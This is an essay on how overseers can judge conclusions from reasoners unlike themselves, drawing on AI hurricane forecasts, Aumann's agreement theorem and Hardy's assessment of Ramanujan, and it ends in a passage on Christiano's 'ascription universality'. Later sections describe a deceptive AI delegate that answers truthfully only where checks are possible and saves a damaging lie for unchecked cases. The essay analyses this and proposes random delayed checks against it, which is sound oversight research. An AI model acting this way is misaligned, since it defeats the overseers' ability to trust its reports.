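# How an overseer can evaluate conclusions reached by cognition unlike its own

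## Why reasoners disagree and what an overseer can check

People often have to act on conclusions reached by methods they could not have used themselves. A patient accepts a diagnosis, a court relies on an expert witness, and an engineer builds to the output of a simulation that nobody could work through by hand. Philosophers discuss when such reliance is reasonable under the headings of testimony and expertise, and computer scientists face the same question when a program gives answers its users cannot reproduce. The question is harder when the reasoner thinks differently from the person who has to decide, rather than just knowing more, because the usual method of checking each step may then be of little use.

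Philippe Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami, faced a decision of this sort on the morning of 25 October 2025. Tropical Storm Melissa was moving slowly towards Jamaica with winds of 70 mph. He was using, among other aids, a Google DeepMind AI model that produces 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions. In roughly 40 of them, Melissa grew into a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet", because the storm's path was still uncertain, and he predicted a landfall at the upper end of Category 4. For the path, he gave weight to the AI models because they had been the best track guidance of the season so far. He set aside the Global Forecast System, a long-established American physics-based model, whose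 predicted track had been east of the others since the storm formed. Three days later Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane with 185 mph winds and killed dozens of people, as Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reported.

Papin was the overseer here, meaning the person or system that must decide whether to accept a conclusion. The DeepMind model was the delegate, the person or system that reached the conclusion. Papin's aids differed in reasoning style, which is the set of concepts, inference steps and search methods a reasoner uses to get from evidence to a conclusion. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that physics-based and AI models both start from the current state of the atmosphere. A physics-based model then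 solves the equations of the atmosphere, while an AI model applies relationships learned from decades of weather data. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told Michigan Public that with an AI model "you don't really know how it came up with that".

A source is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so that nine in ten of the claims it gives 90% are true. Read as a probability, 40 runs out of 50 is 80%. Melissa's arrival as a Category 5 storm does not show that 80% was the right figure, since an event with a 30% chance also happens three times in ten. Only a large set of forecasts can show whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Forecast Verification Report*, using the center's forecasts of whether a disturbance will become a storm. They found that the 48-hour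 forecasts were generally well calibrated, but that some of the lower probabilities in the seven-day forecasts were too low.

The figures should also date from the time of the forecast. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) gives the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall as 80% five days ahead and near 100% three days ahead. Papin, writing about three days ahead, counted roughly 40 runs in 50, much as in the previous cycles. Later runs may explain the difference, but anyone scoring the model should use what forecasters wrote down in October. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every disturbance the long-run average chance of becoming a storm is perfectly calibrated but no help in judging a particular disturbance.

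### Five sources of disagreement

The most common cause of disagreement is different evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gives an example. Two people treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

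Different prior beliefs are more stubborn. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a claim before the evidence in hand, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose that a test comes up positive in 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and in 9% of people who do not (its false-positive rate). One doctor thinks that 1% of patients like this one have the disease, and another thinks 20%. The patient tests positive. Bayes' rule gives

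posterior = (0.90 × prior) / (0.90 × prior + 0.09 × (1 − prior)).

The first doctor expects 10 of every 1,000 patients to be ill. Of those 10, 9 test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy patients, so about 9% of the 98 positives are ill. The second doctor expects 200 of every 1,000 patients to be ill. Of those 200, 180 test positive, as do 72 of the 800 healthy patients, so about 71% of the 252 positives are ill. Neither doctor has made a mistake. The same positive result multiplied the odds of illness by ten for both, but they started with different odds.

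More evidence can bring the two doctors' estimates together. A second positive result takes them to about 50% and 96%, and a third to about 91% and 99.6%, provided that the repeated tests err independently. If something in the patient's blood causes a false positive every time, repeating the test adds no information. An overseer with follow-up results for many such patients can also check whose estimates are better calibrated. If about 9 in 100 of the patients who test positive prove to be ill, the first doctor's estimates were well calibrated and the second's were not, even though both reasoned without error.

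Reasoners sometimes disagree because they use different concepts for the same thing. Two people may expect exactly the same storm and still give different probabilities to the sentence "the hurricane will hit Jamaica", because one takes it to mean that the eye crosses the coast and the other that hurricane-force winds reach the island. The difference is deeper when one party lacks the other's concept altogether. Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, imagines a modern physicist in the year 500 trying to explain how electronics work. Del Rivo expects an advanced AI's concepts of things like dogs and chairs to stay close to ours, since there may be no better way to sort them than by the features people already use. Its concepts will probably differ more in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their theoretical concepts with more useful ones. Del Rivo argues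 from plausibility and offers no measurements.

Reasoners with the same evidence, priors and concepts can still part ways over inference. The disease calculation above has one right answer for each prior, and people miss it badly. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked physicians for the chance of breast cancer after a positive screening mammogram, and the answers ran from 1% to 90%, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Those physicians had a short sum to do. Where the exact answer is out of reach for everyone, as with the atmosphere, even careful reasoners must take shortcuts, and different shortcuts fail in different places. Hogsett counts this as an advantage, since physics-based and AI models make different types of error and a forecaster who sees both gets a better idea of the range of outcomes. (Researchers have measured how far human and AI errors overlap, with less comforting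 results in some settings.)

Finally, reasoners can believe the same thing and report different things because they have different objectives. Cangialosi and colleagues point out that people can plan more steadily when a forecast stays consistent from one six-hourly cycle to the next. A forecaster who cares about that has a reason to move the published track only part of the way when new data come in. Individual models don't make this adjustment and can "wildly flip" between cycles, says Dan Brown of the hurricane center in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The forecaster's caution is not dishonest. A surveyor who reports less damp in the house because the seller is paying is also influenced by an objective other than accuracy.

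### Aumann's theorem and where each source escapes it

Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved that two people cannot disagree about the probability of an event if they have the same prior and their posteriors for the event are common knowledge between them. Common knowledge requires that both know the two posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end. A public announcement between people who trust each other achieves this.

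The proof is a few lines long, and Aumann himself called the observation mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. Picture all the ways the world might be. Each person's information divides these possibilities into cells, and the person knows which cell contains the truth but nothing finer. Let P be the smallest set of possibilities that contains the truth and that both people's cells fill exactly, with none sticking out over the edge. P is what the two have in common knowledge. If the first person's posterior for an event A is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every one of that person's cells inside P. So in each cell the probability of A together with the cell is q₁ times the probability of the cell, and adding up the cells gives

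p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P).

The same reasoning with the second person's cells gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P), so q₁ = q₂. Similarly, if every class in a school averages 60 marks, the whole school averages 60, so no other way of dividing the same pupils can make every group average 65.

Without the endless chain of knowing, two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as Aumann shows in an example with four equally likely states. The states are numbered 1 to 4, the event A is "1 or 4", and the true state is 1. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and so gives A a probability of 1/2. The second can tell only {1, 2, 3} from {4}, and so gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but the second cannot rule out state 3, where the first would not know what the second thinks. If they then speak in turn, the second says "one third", which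 rules out state 4 for both. The first repeats "one half", which rules out state 3, because in that state the first would now say "zero". The second is left with {1, 2} and moves to 1/2.

Disagreement that comes from different evidence is consistent with everything Aumann assumed about the reasoners. They lack only common knowledge of their posteriors, and they can gain it through conversation, even if they exchange only their probabilities and never the evidence behind them. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Agreement to within a tenth takes on the order of a hundred bits.

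Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, so it doesn't apply to people with different priors. If each of the two doctors knows the other's prior and thinks it is wrong, they can keep telling each other 9% and 71% without either having a reason to move. Whether rational people can differ like this is an old dispute. The economist John Harsanyi held that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann remarked that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing, but he did not think the evidence was conclusive.

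Aumann's result rests on the unstated assumption that both people are assigning probabilities to the same event, which fails when they use different concepts. Halpern and Kets dropped this assumption in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) and found that people with a common prior can then agree to disagree, even when each understands perfectly how the other interprets the statement. They also found that the closer the two interpretations are, the less room there is to agree to disagree, so a small mismatch in vocabulary need not cause a large disagreement.

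Differences in inference break the assumption that each posterior is the exact result of updating the prior on the evidence. Aumann recognized this and offered it as a possible defense of Harsanyi, since people may respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculation. Limited computing power is not in principle a barrier to agreement. Aaronson gives a procedure that agents with limited resources can follow, and nobody could distinguish its transcript from a conversation between perfect Bayesians. But both parties have to follow the procedure, and a physics-based weather model and an AI weather model don't.

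Two reasoners with different objectives don't meet the condition that they "trust each other", because either may shade its report, and a shaded report does not make its posterior common knowledge. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends agreement results to people and AI systems without a common prior. In its analysis too, agents that do not cooperate may never converge.

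Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without listing. The parties must have common knowledge of which prior they share, that each updates on it in the standard way, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman constructs six cases in which two people meet these conditions but still disagree, with full knowledge of each other's probabilities, because some of the conditions are not common knowledge. Aaronson had concluded that, once complexity was ruled out as an obstacle, attention should return to where differences in priors come from. On Lederman's account, this overlooks disagreements between people who share a prior. An overseer usually lacks this common knowledge with an unfamiliar delegate, and so may rationally continue to disagree with it even if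 it reasons flawlessly from the overseer's own prior.

In practice the theorem works best as a diagnostic. An overseer who disagrees with a delegate can trade evidence first, since that is the easiest remedy. If they still disagree, the remaining possible causes are priors, vocabulary, methods of inference and motives, and the overseer can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Checking the conclusion, the process or the source

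An overseer who cannot settle a disagreement by talking may still be able to check the conclusion itself. Factoring is the standard example of a problem where checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person might divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed at the twenty-third, which is 83. Checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. The gap widens fast as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, whereas finding a 20-digit factor by trial division can mean trying divisors up to 10²⁰. Faster methods of factoring exist, but for a suitably chosen 600-digit number, no publicly known method would finish on today's computers in any practical amount of time, while multiplying its factors back together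 takes a fraction of a second.

The person who multiplies the factors does not need to know whether the delegate found them through an ingenious theory, by luck or by copying them from someone else. Computer scientists call the pair of factors a certificate, an object that lets an overseer confirm a conclusion without knowing how anyone found it. In mathematics, a formal proof that a machine can check serves the same purpose. A certificate confirms only a specific claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that 8,051 has these factors, but a delegate's claim that some other number has no factors needs a different kind of evidence.

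Many questions offer no such shortcut. Papin could not test a forecast for 28 October on 25 October. NOAA, the hurricane center's parent agency, reports that the official track issued four days before landfall missed by only 11 nautical miles, but this could be confirmed only after Jamaica's time to prepare had passed. Questions about what would have happened otherwise are even harder to check. If a delegate claims that evacuating a day earlier would have saved a hundred lives, no one can observe the outcome of that earlier evacuation, and judging the claim takes about as much work as arriving at it.

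An overseer can also check the process by going through the steps that led to the conclusion, as a teacher does with long division. The overseer has to be able to see and follow the steps, and needs some reason to believe that they produced the answer. A shared reasoning style matters most for this kind of check. In an interview for *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), Franklin called AI models "kind of a black box" and complained that they are "not tied to physics", so a forecaster's sense of what the atmosphere can do is less help in judging their output. Hogsett says that research into why a model gave its answer is still under way.

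Papin had physical reasons of his own to expect rapid strengthening. The storm had become upright, and it sat over water of 30–31°C with the highest heat content in the Atlantic basin. These reasons supported a conclusion similar to the model's and raised his confidence, but they showed him nothing about how the model had reached its conclusion.

That leaves the reliability of the source, which an overseer can judge with no view of the process at all, given enough past cases with known outcomes. The hurricane center measures this as skill, defined as

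skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the forecast's average error and e_b is the error of a crude baseline. For tracks the baseline uses only climate averages and the persistence of the storm's current behaviour. A skill of zero means that the forecast does no better than that. By this measure the center's own Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 scored between 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 and 60 hours, and Cangialosi and colleagues found that the DeepMind model slightly outdid them from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Hogsett told Freedman that such results over a whole season matter more than any one storm. The forecasters evidently took them seriously, since in 2026 they added the model to some of the blended forecasts that they use as guidance, as The Straits Times reports.

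A record of this kind applies only to a particular source on a particular type of question. The European Centre, which runs the best-known physics-based model, also had an AI model in use in 2025. The AI model beat the physics-based one on storm tracks, but on intensity it showed "no skill whatsoever", according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). An overseer who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have done no better than the baseline. Kate Musgrave, who evaluates AI models at Colorado State University, told Michigan Public that AI models predict a storm's path well because they capture the large-scale influences that govern it. She said intensity is harder for them, and that Google's model could predict it because its makers had added data on how past hurricanes developed. Knowing roughly how a source reaches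 its conclusions, even without following the steps, can therefore help an overseer guess which other types of question its record applies to.

### Unfamiliar reasoning and hostile aims

Strangeness and bad faith are separate problems. No forecaster can retrace how the DeepMind model reaches its forecasts, but nobody suspects that its forecasts for Jamaica are deliberately misleading. An embezzling bookkeeper, on the other hand, may use exactly the accounting rules that the auditor learned at college, since the fraud depends on the entries looking normal. Del Rivo's account keeps the two problems apart. It holds that we can learn what someone believes by asking only if they are honest, have a language and share our ontology (the basic stock of things we take the world to contain) at least in outline. A delegate can have either honesty or a shared ontology without the other.

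Alien concepts and hostility interact. Del Rivo argues that an AI which worked with alien concepts would find it easier to mislead, because even its honest explanations would be hard to follow and hard to tell from false ones. Hostility also weakens some checks much more than others. An overseer can catch a false factorisation by multiplying the factors, whoever supplied them, but a track record is less reliable against a hostile delegate. An honest delegate's mistakes do not depend on whether anyone will look, so the cases the overseer can score are a fair guide to similar cases the overseer can't. A deceptive delegate can be accurate when the overseer will be able to check the answer and lie only when the overseer won't, and its record will look the same as an honest delegate's.

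## Hardy and Ramanujan: trusting results from a track record

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust who had twice failed his college examinations. It came with pages of theorems and almost no explanation of how Ramanujan had found them. Bruce Berndt, in *How much of Ramanujan's work has been lost?*, counts 67 results in this first letter, from which at least two pages are missing. Ramanujan sent a second letter in February.

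*Ramanujan's Notebooks Part 1* (Berndt, 1985) repeats a second-hand report that Ramanujan had written to two other mathematicians in England before he wrote to Hardy, probably H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, and that both returned his letters without comment. Hardy also dismissed Ramanujan's letter at first, but changed his mind that evening after going through it with his colleague J. E. Littlewood.

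### What Hardy could check

In *Ramanujan* (1940), Hardy describes how he judged Ramanujan's letters, using fifteen formulas that he thought fairly representative. Some were already in print, including a formula of Laplace that Jacobi had proved, one of Bauer's, and one from a 1907 paper by L. J. Rogers. Two were definite integrals, and Hardy, an expert on these, proved both with more trouble than he had expected. Several infinite series looked to him like special cases of general theorems that Ramanujan was keeping to himself.

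Three continued fractions "defeated me completely", Hardy wrote. One of them, in modern notation, is

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5).

A few minutes of calculation shows that both sides of the formula begin 0.998136. This is evidence for the formula, but it doesn't help us see where the formula came from. Hardy argued that these formulas must be true because, if they were false, nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered whether Ramanujan might be a fraud, but decided that he was honest because great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

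He was right about the three fractions, which Rogers and G. N. Watson later proved. But the last two of his fifteen formulas were not right. One of them concerns the coefficient of xⁿ in 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …), which Ramanujan gave as the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)),

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from the exponential. For n = 10 this comes to 231.94, and the true coefficient is 232. The formula picks the right whole number for every n from 1 to 10, but it doesn't do so for every n. Hardy called it one of the most fruitful false statements Ramanujan ever made, because correcting it led to their joint work on partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum).

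Hardy's argument from imagination therefore supports less than he claimed. Nobody invents such formulas without a substantial theory, but that theory can be wrong in places.

Hardy replied to Ramanujan's first letter by asking for proofs. Ramanujan's answer of 27 February 1913 appears in Hardy's obituary of him, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*. Ramanujan had told an earlier correspondent that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12 under his theory, and he expected Hardy to direct him to the lunatic asylum on hearing this. He proposed instead that Hardy verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis".

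The sum is an example of two people using the same name for different concepts. In the ordinary sense, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … has no finite sum, because the running total grows without limit. Ramanujan attached to each such series a number that he called its "constant", and Hardy later made this theory rigorous. An overseer in 1913 who read the equation in the ordinary sense would have marked it wrong.

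Ramanujan asked Hardy to conclude only that there was some truth in his method, which is about as much as a run of verified results can establish. Hardy had little else to go on. Even after years of working with Ramanujan, he wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could give no coherent account of the process.

### Berndt's verification of the notebooks

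Most of what Ramanujan found before he left for England in 1914 is in his notebooks, again with almost no proofs. Checking them took far longer than Hardy could have waited. Hardy told a colleague that a paper on one chapter had taken him three to four months of hard work. Watson and B. M. Wilson began to edit the notebooks in 1929, expecting the work to take five years, but never finished. Berndt took up the job decades later with the help of Wilson's notes, and set out to prove each entry or cite a proof in the literature. The first of his five volumes deals with 759 results.

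In an interview quoted in *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2019), Berndt, who had been through every entry, said he had not kept a count of the serious mistakes but estimated "maybe five or ten out of over 3,000 results". The interview gives the total as 3,542 theorems, whereas Dixit, in *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, gives Berndt's count as 3,254. Ten mistakes would be about 0.3% of either total.

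That record is astonishing, but it depends on reading the formulas charitably. Ramanujan rarely stated the conditions under which a formula holds, and Berndt often had to find a proof before he could tell what they were. Several entries look false until one interprets the notation correctly. For instance, Ramanujan's symbol for the sum of 1/n up to x sometimes means exactly that, sometimes a smooth function that agrees with it at whole numbers, and sometimes only an approximation to it. Someone who used the formulas as written would have gotten errors more than 0.3% of the time.

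The notebooks also show that a referee who judged Ramanujan's results by his arguments would have rejected at least one true theorem. Entry 10 of Chapter 3 is a general approximation for a class of power series, which Berndt calls beautiful, useful and deep. Ramanujan sketched a proof, but it isn't valid for any of the examples he gives. Berndt thinks that with stricter training, Ramanujan would have held back whatever he could not prove, and mathematics would have lost many of these results.

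### Why the prime number formulas failed

Ramanujan considered his work on the distribution of prime numbers his most important. Hardy's obituary of him calls the work he did on it in India "definitely wrong". The proofs were invalid, as Hardy had expected, but many of the results were also false.

The question is how many primes there are below a given number x, a count that mathematicians write as π(x). Gauss had proposed the approximation li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x. A finer approximation, due to Riemann, subtracts some corrections:

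R(x) = li(x) − ½ li(x^(1/2)) − ⅓ li(x^(1/3)) − …

Ramanujan also found this series, very likely independently. In his letters he claimed that, for x up to 100 million, it gives the number of primes up to x generally with no error and in some cases with an error of 1 or 2. He also claimed that the error stays small and finite however large x becomes. His examples, at x = 50, 300 and 1,000, had errors of −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2.

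Hardy compares both approximations with actual counts of the primes. A plus sign means that the approximation is too high.

| x | Primes below x | Error of li(x) | Error of R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,592 | +38 | −5 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | +339 | +88 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | +755 | +97 |

An error of 97 in 5.8 million is far more than 1 or 2, but it is still tiny, and Hardy was not surprised that the agreement had misled Ramanujan. Ernst Meissel had published his counts for large x by 1885, so in 1913 anyone could have refuted the first claim by working out R(x) at 100 million and comparing it with his count. The second claim is about what happens beyond the end of any table, so no table could refute it.

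The errors come from the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so facts about ζ translate into facts about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex values of s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many complex numbers whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. These complex zeros appear in an exact formula for ψ(x), a count of the primes and their powers up to x in which each power of a prime p has weight log p:

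ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − log 2π − ½ log(1 − 1/x²).

The sum runs over the complex zeros ρ. Suppose that they all have real part ½, which is the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved. The zeros then come in pairs ½ ± iγ, and each pair contributes a wave that rises and falls as x grows. In terms of the number of primes, the height of the wave is about

2√x / (|ρ| log x).

For the pair of zeros nearest the real axis, γ is about 14.13, so the wave is less than one prime high at x = 1,000. It is about 77 primes high at 100 million and about 380,000 at 10¹⁶. Ramanujan's examples all used values of x where the waves are too small to notice. R(x) leaves the waves out, and Hardy described Ramanujan's theory as what the theory of primes might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros. Berndt (1994), in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, likewise attributes part of the trouble to Ramanujan's assumption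 that all the zeros are real.

Littlewood found how badly numerical evidence can mislead on this subject. In the table li(x) is always too high, and it was too high at every value for which anyone had data. Gauss and others thought it very likely that li(x) would always be too high. In 1914 Littlewood proved that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often.

The waves explain how this is possible. The main reason that li(x) comes out too high is the first correction in R(x), which is roughly √x/log x. The first wave is only about 14% as high as that. But there are infinitely many waves, and the sum of their heights is infinite, so if enough of them peak together they outweigh the correction. Littlewood showed that such alignments do keep occurring. (If the Riemann hypothesis is false, some waves grow faster than √x, and the reversal is easier to prove.)

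The sign of π(x) − li(x) keeps changing, which disproves both Gauss's claim and Ramanujan's second claim. If the error of R(x) stayed bounded, the correction terms in R(x) would put π(x) further and further below li(x), and the sign would eventually stop changing.

Littlewood's proof gave no value of x at which a reversal occurs. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, showed that one happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Later work has lowered this bound to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is still far beyond the reach of any count of primes. An overseer who had tested Gauss's conjecture on a new value of x every second since the Big Bang would have seen it hold every time, even though it is false.

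After Ramanujan arrived in England, Hardy saw his argument and could say exactly where it failed. At one step Ramanujan knew that the combination φ(y) − φ(2y) + φ(3y) − … tends to a limit as y shrinks to zero, and wrongly concluded that φ(y) does too. If φ(y) is y^(−1−ia) with a = 2π/log 2, for example, it oscillates more and more wildly, but the oscillations cancel and the combination is always zero. At another step he replaced a sum over powers of 2 with an integral, and so lost an oscillation of about one part in 100,000. When Hardy objected, Ramanujan amended the formula to include it.

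Hardy says that an expert would have known Ramanujan's proof was wrong without finding either mistake. It used no theory of complex functions, and Hardy thought it obvious that no such proof could prove the prime number theorem (the statement that π(x) is approximately x/log x). He was right about Ramanujan's proof. But an expert's sense of what a style of reasoning can't achieve is itself a guess from past cases, and Hardy's turned out to be mistaken in 1949, when Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs of the theorem that use no complex function theory.

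### Two hypotheses that predict the same record

Alex Zhu used Ramanujan as a test case for AI oversight in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, asking whether explicit verbal reasoning could match an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did. (HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of himself, who can do the same.) Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher whose ideas Zhu was questioning, then argued with Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, about how far a track record can justify trust.

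Christiano held that an overseer may rely on an intuition simply "because it works". The overseer checks some outputs of a process P and comes to believe that P outputs true statements. The overseer can then trust P on claims that nobody can check, provided that "P outputs true statements" was initially more probable than "P outputs true statements just in the cases I can check". Dai replied that under this rule the second hypothesis could still end up with a probability of almost 50%, which did not seem safe.

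The arithmetic supports Dai. Suppose that Hardy verifies 60 results and every one is true. This record has a probability of 1 under both "true everywhere" and "true only where I can check", so it multiplies the odds between them by 1, whereas the positive test multiplied both doctors' odds of illness by ten. If Hardy began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "true everywhere", they stay at 9 to 1 however many results he checks and finds true.

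The record is evidence against other hypotheses. If Ramanujan were right 90% of the time on every kind of question, the probability of 60 successes in a row would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0018. The record is about 556 times as probable under "true everywhere" as under that hypothesis.

A run of successes can make the overseer much more confident in a source while also raising the probability of the dangerous hypothesis, that the source is right only where the overseer can check. Suppose Hardy starts with 45% on "true everywhere", 5% on "true only where I can check" and 50% on "right 90% of the time". After the 60 successes, these become about 90%, 10% and 0.2%. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis has doubled because the successes nearly ruled out "right 90% of the time". Dai's figure comes from a less favourable start, with 26% on "true everywhere" and 24% on "true only where I can check".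 The second then ends at 48%, even though Christiano's condition holds.

Hardy's argument about frauds depended entirely on the prior. A great mathematician and a sufficiently skilled humbug could have sent him the same letter, so he asked which sort of person is more common.

The description "true only where I can check" can fit an honest delegate fairly well, though it sounds like a description of a liar. As Hardy wrote in his obituary of Ramanujan, Ramanujan worked to an unusual degree by induction from numerical examples. He would have rejected any formula that failed at small values of x. The false formulas he kept were therefore ones whose errors didn't show up in numerical tests at small x, and an overseer who repeated those tests would have found nothing wrong. When a delegate has already used the overseer's check to filter its own work, the overseer learns very little from seeing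 that work pass.

To tell the two hypotheses apart, an overseer needs to check claims that seemed uncheckable when the delegate made them, because those are the claims for which the hypotheses predict different results. One way is to have the delegate commit to many such claims, then pick some at random and do whatever it takes to settle them, whether that means working on a proof for a year or waiting for events. The delegate must not be able to guess which claims the overseer will pick or which ones the overseer will later be able to settle.

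The number of checks needed depends on how often the delegate would be wrong when unwatched. If half of its apparently uncheckable claims would be false under the second hypothesis, finding that ten chosen at random are all true multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 9,200 to 1. If only one in twenty would be false, it takes 135 successful checks to multiply the odds by 1,000. If one in a thousand would be false, a hundred successful checks improve the odds by only about 10%.

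Berndt's project was a delayed check of this sort, and it was more thorough than a random sample because he went through every entry. Ramanujan could not have known which formulas mathematicians would be able to prove seventy years later. For his series and continued fractions, the project ruled out the hypothesis that his results were true only where Hardy could check them. Littlewood's theorem was a delayed check on his work on primes, and that work failed it. Hardy had neither check when he read the first letter, and there may be claims that nobody will ever settle.

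Christiano did not think a track record was always enough either. The hard case for him was a process that pursues its own goals and "outputs true statements in order to earn your trust" so that it can exploit that trust later. Such a process might make its one false statement only when believing it would do the most damage, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. He thought the overseer would need to know what is going on inside the process, and he proposed this as the standard for overseers.

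### How strange was Ramanujan's reasoning?

The people who knew Ramanujan's work best doubted that he had a mind unlike Hardy's, although the discussion so far assumes that he did. Hardy was not confident of the answer, but believed that all mathematicians think "at bottom, in the same kind of way". Ramanujan had an extraordinary memory, yet he multiplied large numbers by the ordinary method. When he and Major MacMahon independently calculated a table of partitions, MacMahon was generally slightly quicker and more accurate.

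Berndt takes the same view. He told The Hindu that every one of Ramanujan's theorems "was worked out, and not devised in a flash". The working is missing for ordinary reasons. Paper was expensive, so Ramanujan did most of his mathematics on a slate and copied out only the results. He modelled his mathematical writing on G. S. Carr's *Synopsis*, an exam-preparation list of some 6,000 theorems with few and sketchy proofs. The notebooks were for his own use, and he probably assumed he could reconstruct a proof whenever he needed one.

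Berndt can often tell from a sketch or from neighbouring entries in the notebooks how Ramanujan argued, but he writes that for most of the work "we have no idea how Ramanujan made his discoveries". We can reasonably infer that Ramanujan worked these out step by step, because he did so in the cases where the steps are visible. Like Hardy's trust in the continued fractions, this inference relies on a track record to judge cases that nobody can inspect.

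If Berndt is right, we can learn less about alien reasoners from the episode than Zhu's question implies. Hardy and Ramanujan used the same numbers and mostly the same notation, and within a few years Ramanujan had learned what Hardy meant by a proof. The arithmetic of the 60 successes is the same for any delegate, human or not, but Hardy's prior is harder to carry over. He could judge how rare a brilliant fraud is because he had spent his life among mathematicians, while an overseer meeting a new kind of reasoner has no such experience.

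## Christiano's proposal: an overseer that knows whatever the delegate knows

Christiano's remedy for a delegate with hidden plans was an overseer that knows whatever the delegate knows. In *Towards formalizing universality* he tries to define such an overseer, which he calls ascription universal. He chose a clumsy name on purpose, because he regarded the definition as preliminary and wanted to save the better word for a better definition.

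Christiano wanted an overseer that knows whatever the delegate knows because he had proposed training AI systems by having people judge their work with the help of other AI systems. This can succeed only if the people and their helpers can follow whatever reasoning the trained system uses. If some kinds of reasoning work well but people fundamentally can't understand them, the judges will miss things the system knows.

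### Ascribing beliefs to a program

We can easily find out what the overseer believes by asking it. If we ask whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two and it answers "probably", then it believes there probably are. An overseer is only useful to us if it answers in our language, so Christiano counts only the beliefs it reports.

The delegate can be any computation, and it may be unable to answer questions. Christiano gives several ways to work out what such a program believes. One is to assume that a chess program is trying to win, and ask what it must believe for its moves to make sense. Another is to ask how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number had not been prime, then in a sense it knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this "would have" precise,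 because a prime number could not have been composite.

These methods can give different results for the same program. If we assume that the chess program is trying to pass for a human player, we infer from its moves what it believes about people instead. Christiano requires his overseer to match the beliefs that come out of every reasonable method. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard work of finding the answer itself, so a program that prints "yes" in reply to everything does not count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer.

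One commenter objected that behaviour alone can't settle what an agent believes, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and irrationality. Christiano's definition doesn't require a single answer. Adding silly readings of a program doesn't make the overseer's task harder, since the overseer can easily do better than beliefs that no real work has made accurate. The weak point is the word "reasonable", which he leaves undefined and calls the biggest source of informality in the proposal.

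### Dominance

Next, we need to define when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. The better-informed set need not be more accurate on every question. Suppose a hidden card is the king of hearts and someone truthfully tells you that it is red. You now know more, but your probability that the card is a diamond has risen from 1/4 to 1/2, which is further from the truth.

Christiano therefore defines "better informed" by whom we would trust. One set of beliefs dominates another if

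E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The symbols have the following meanings.

- E stands for the expectations of whoever is assessing the arrangement, such as the engineers who built it.
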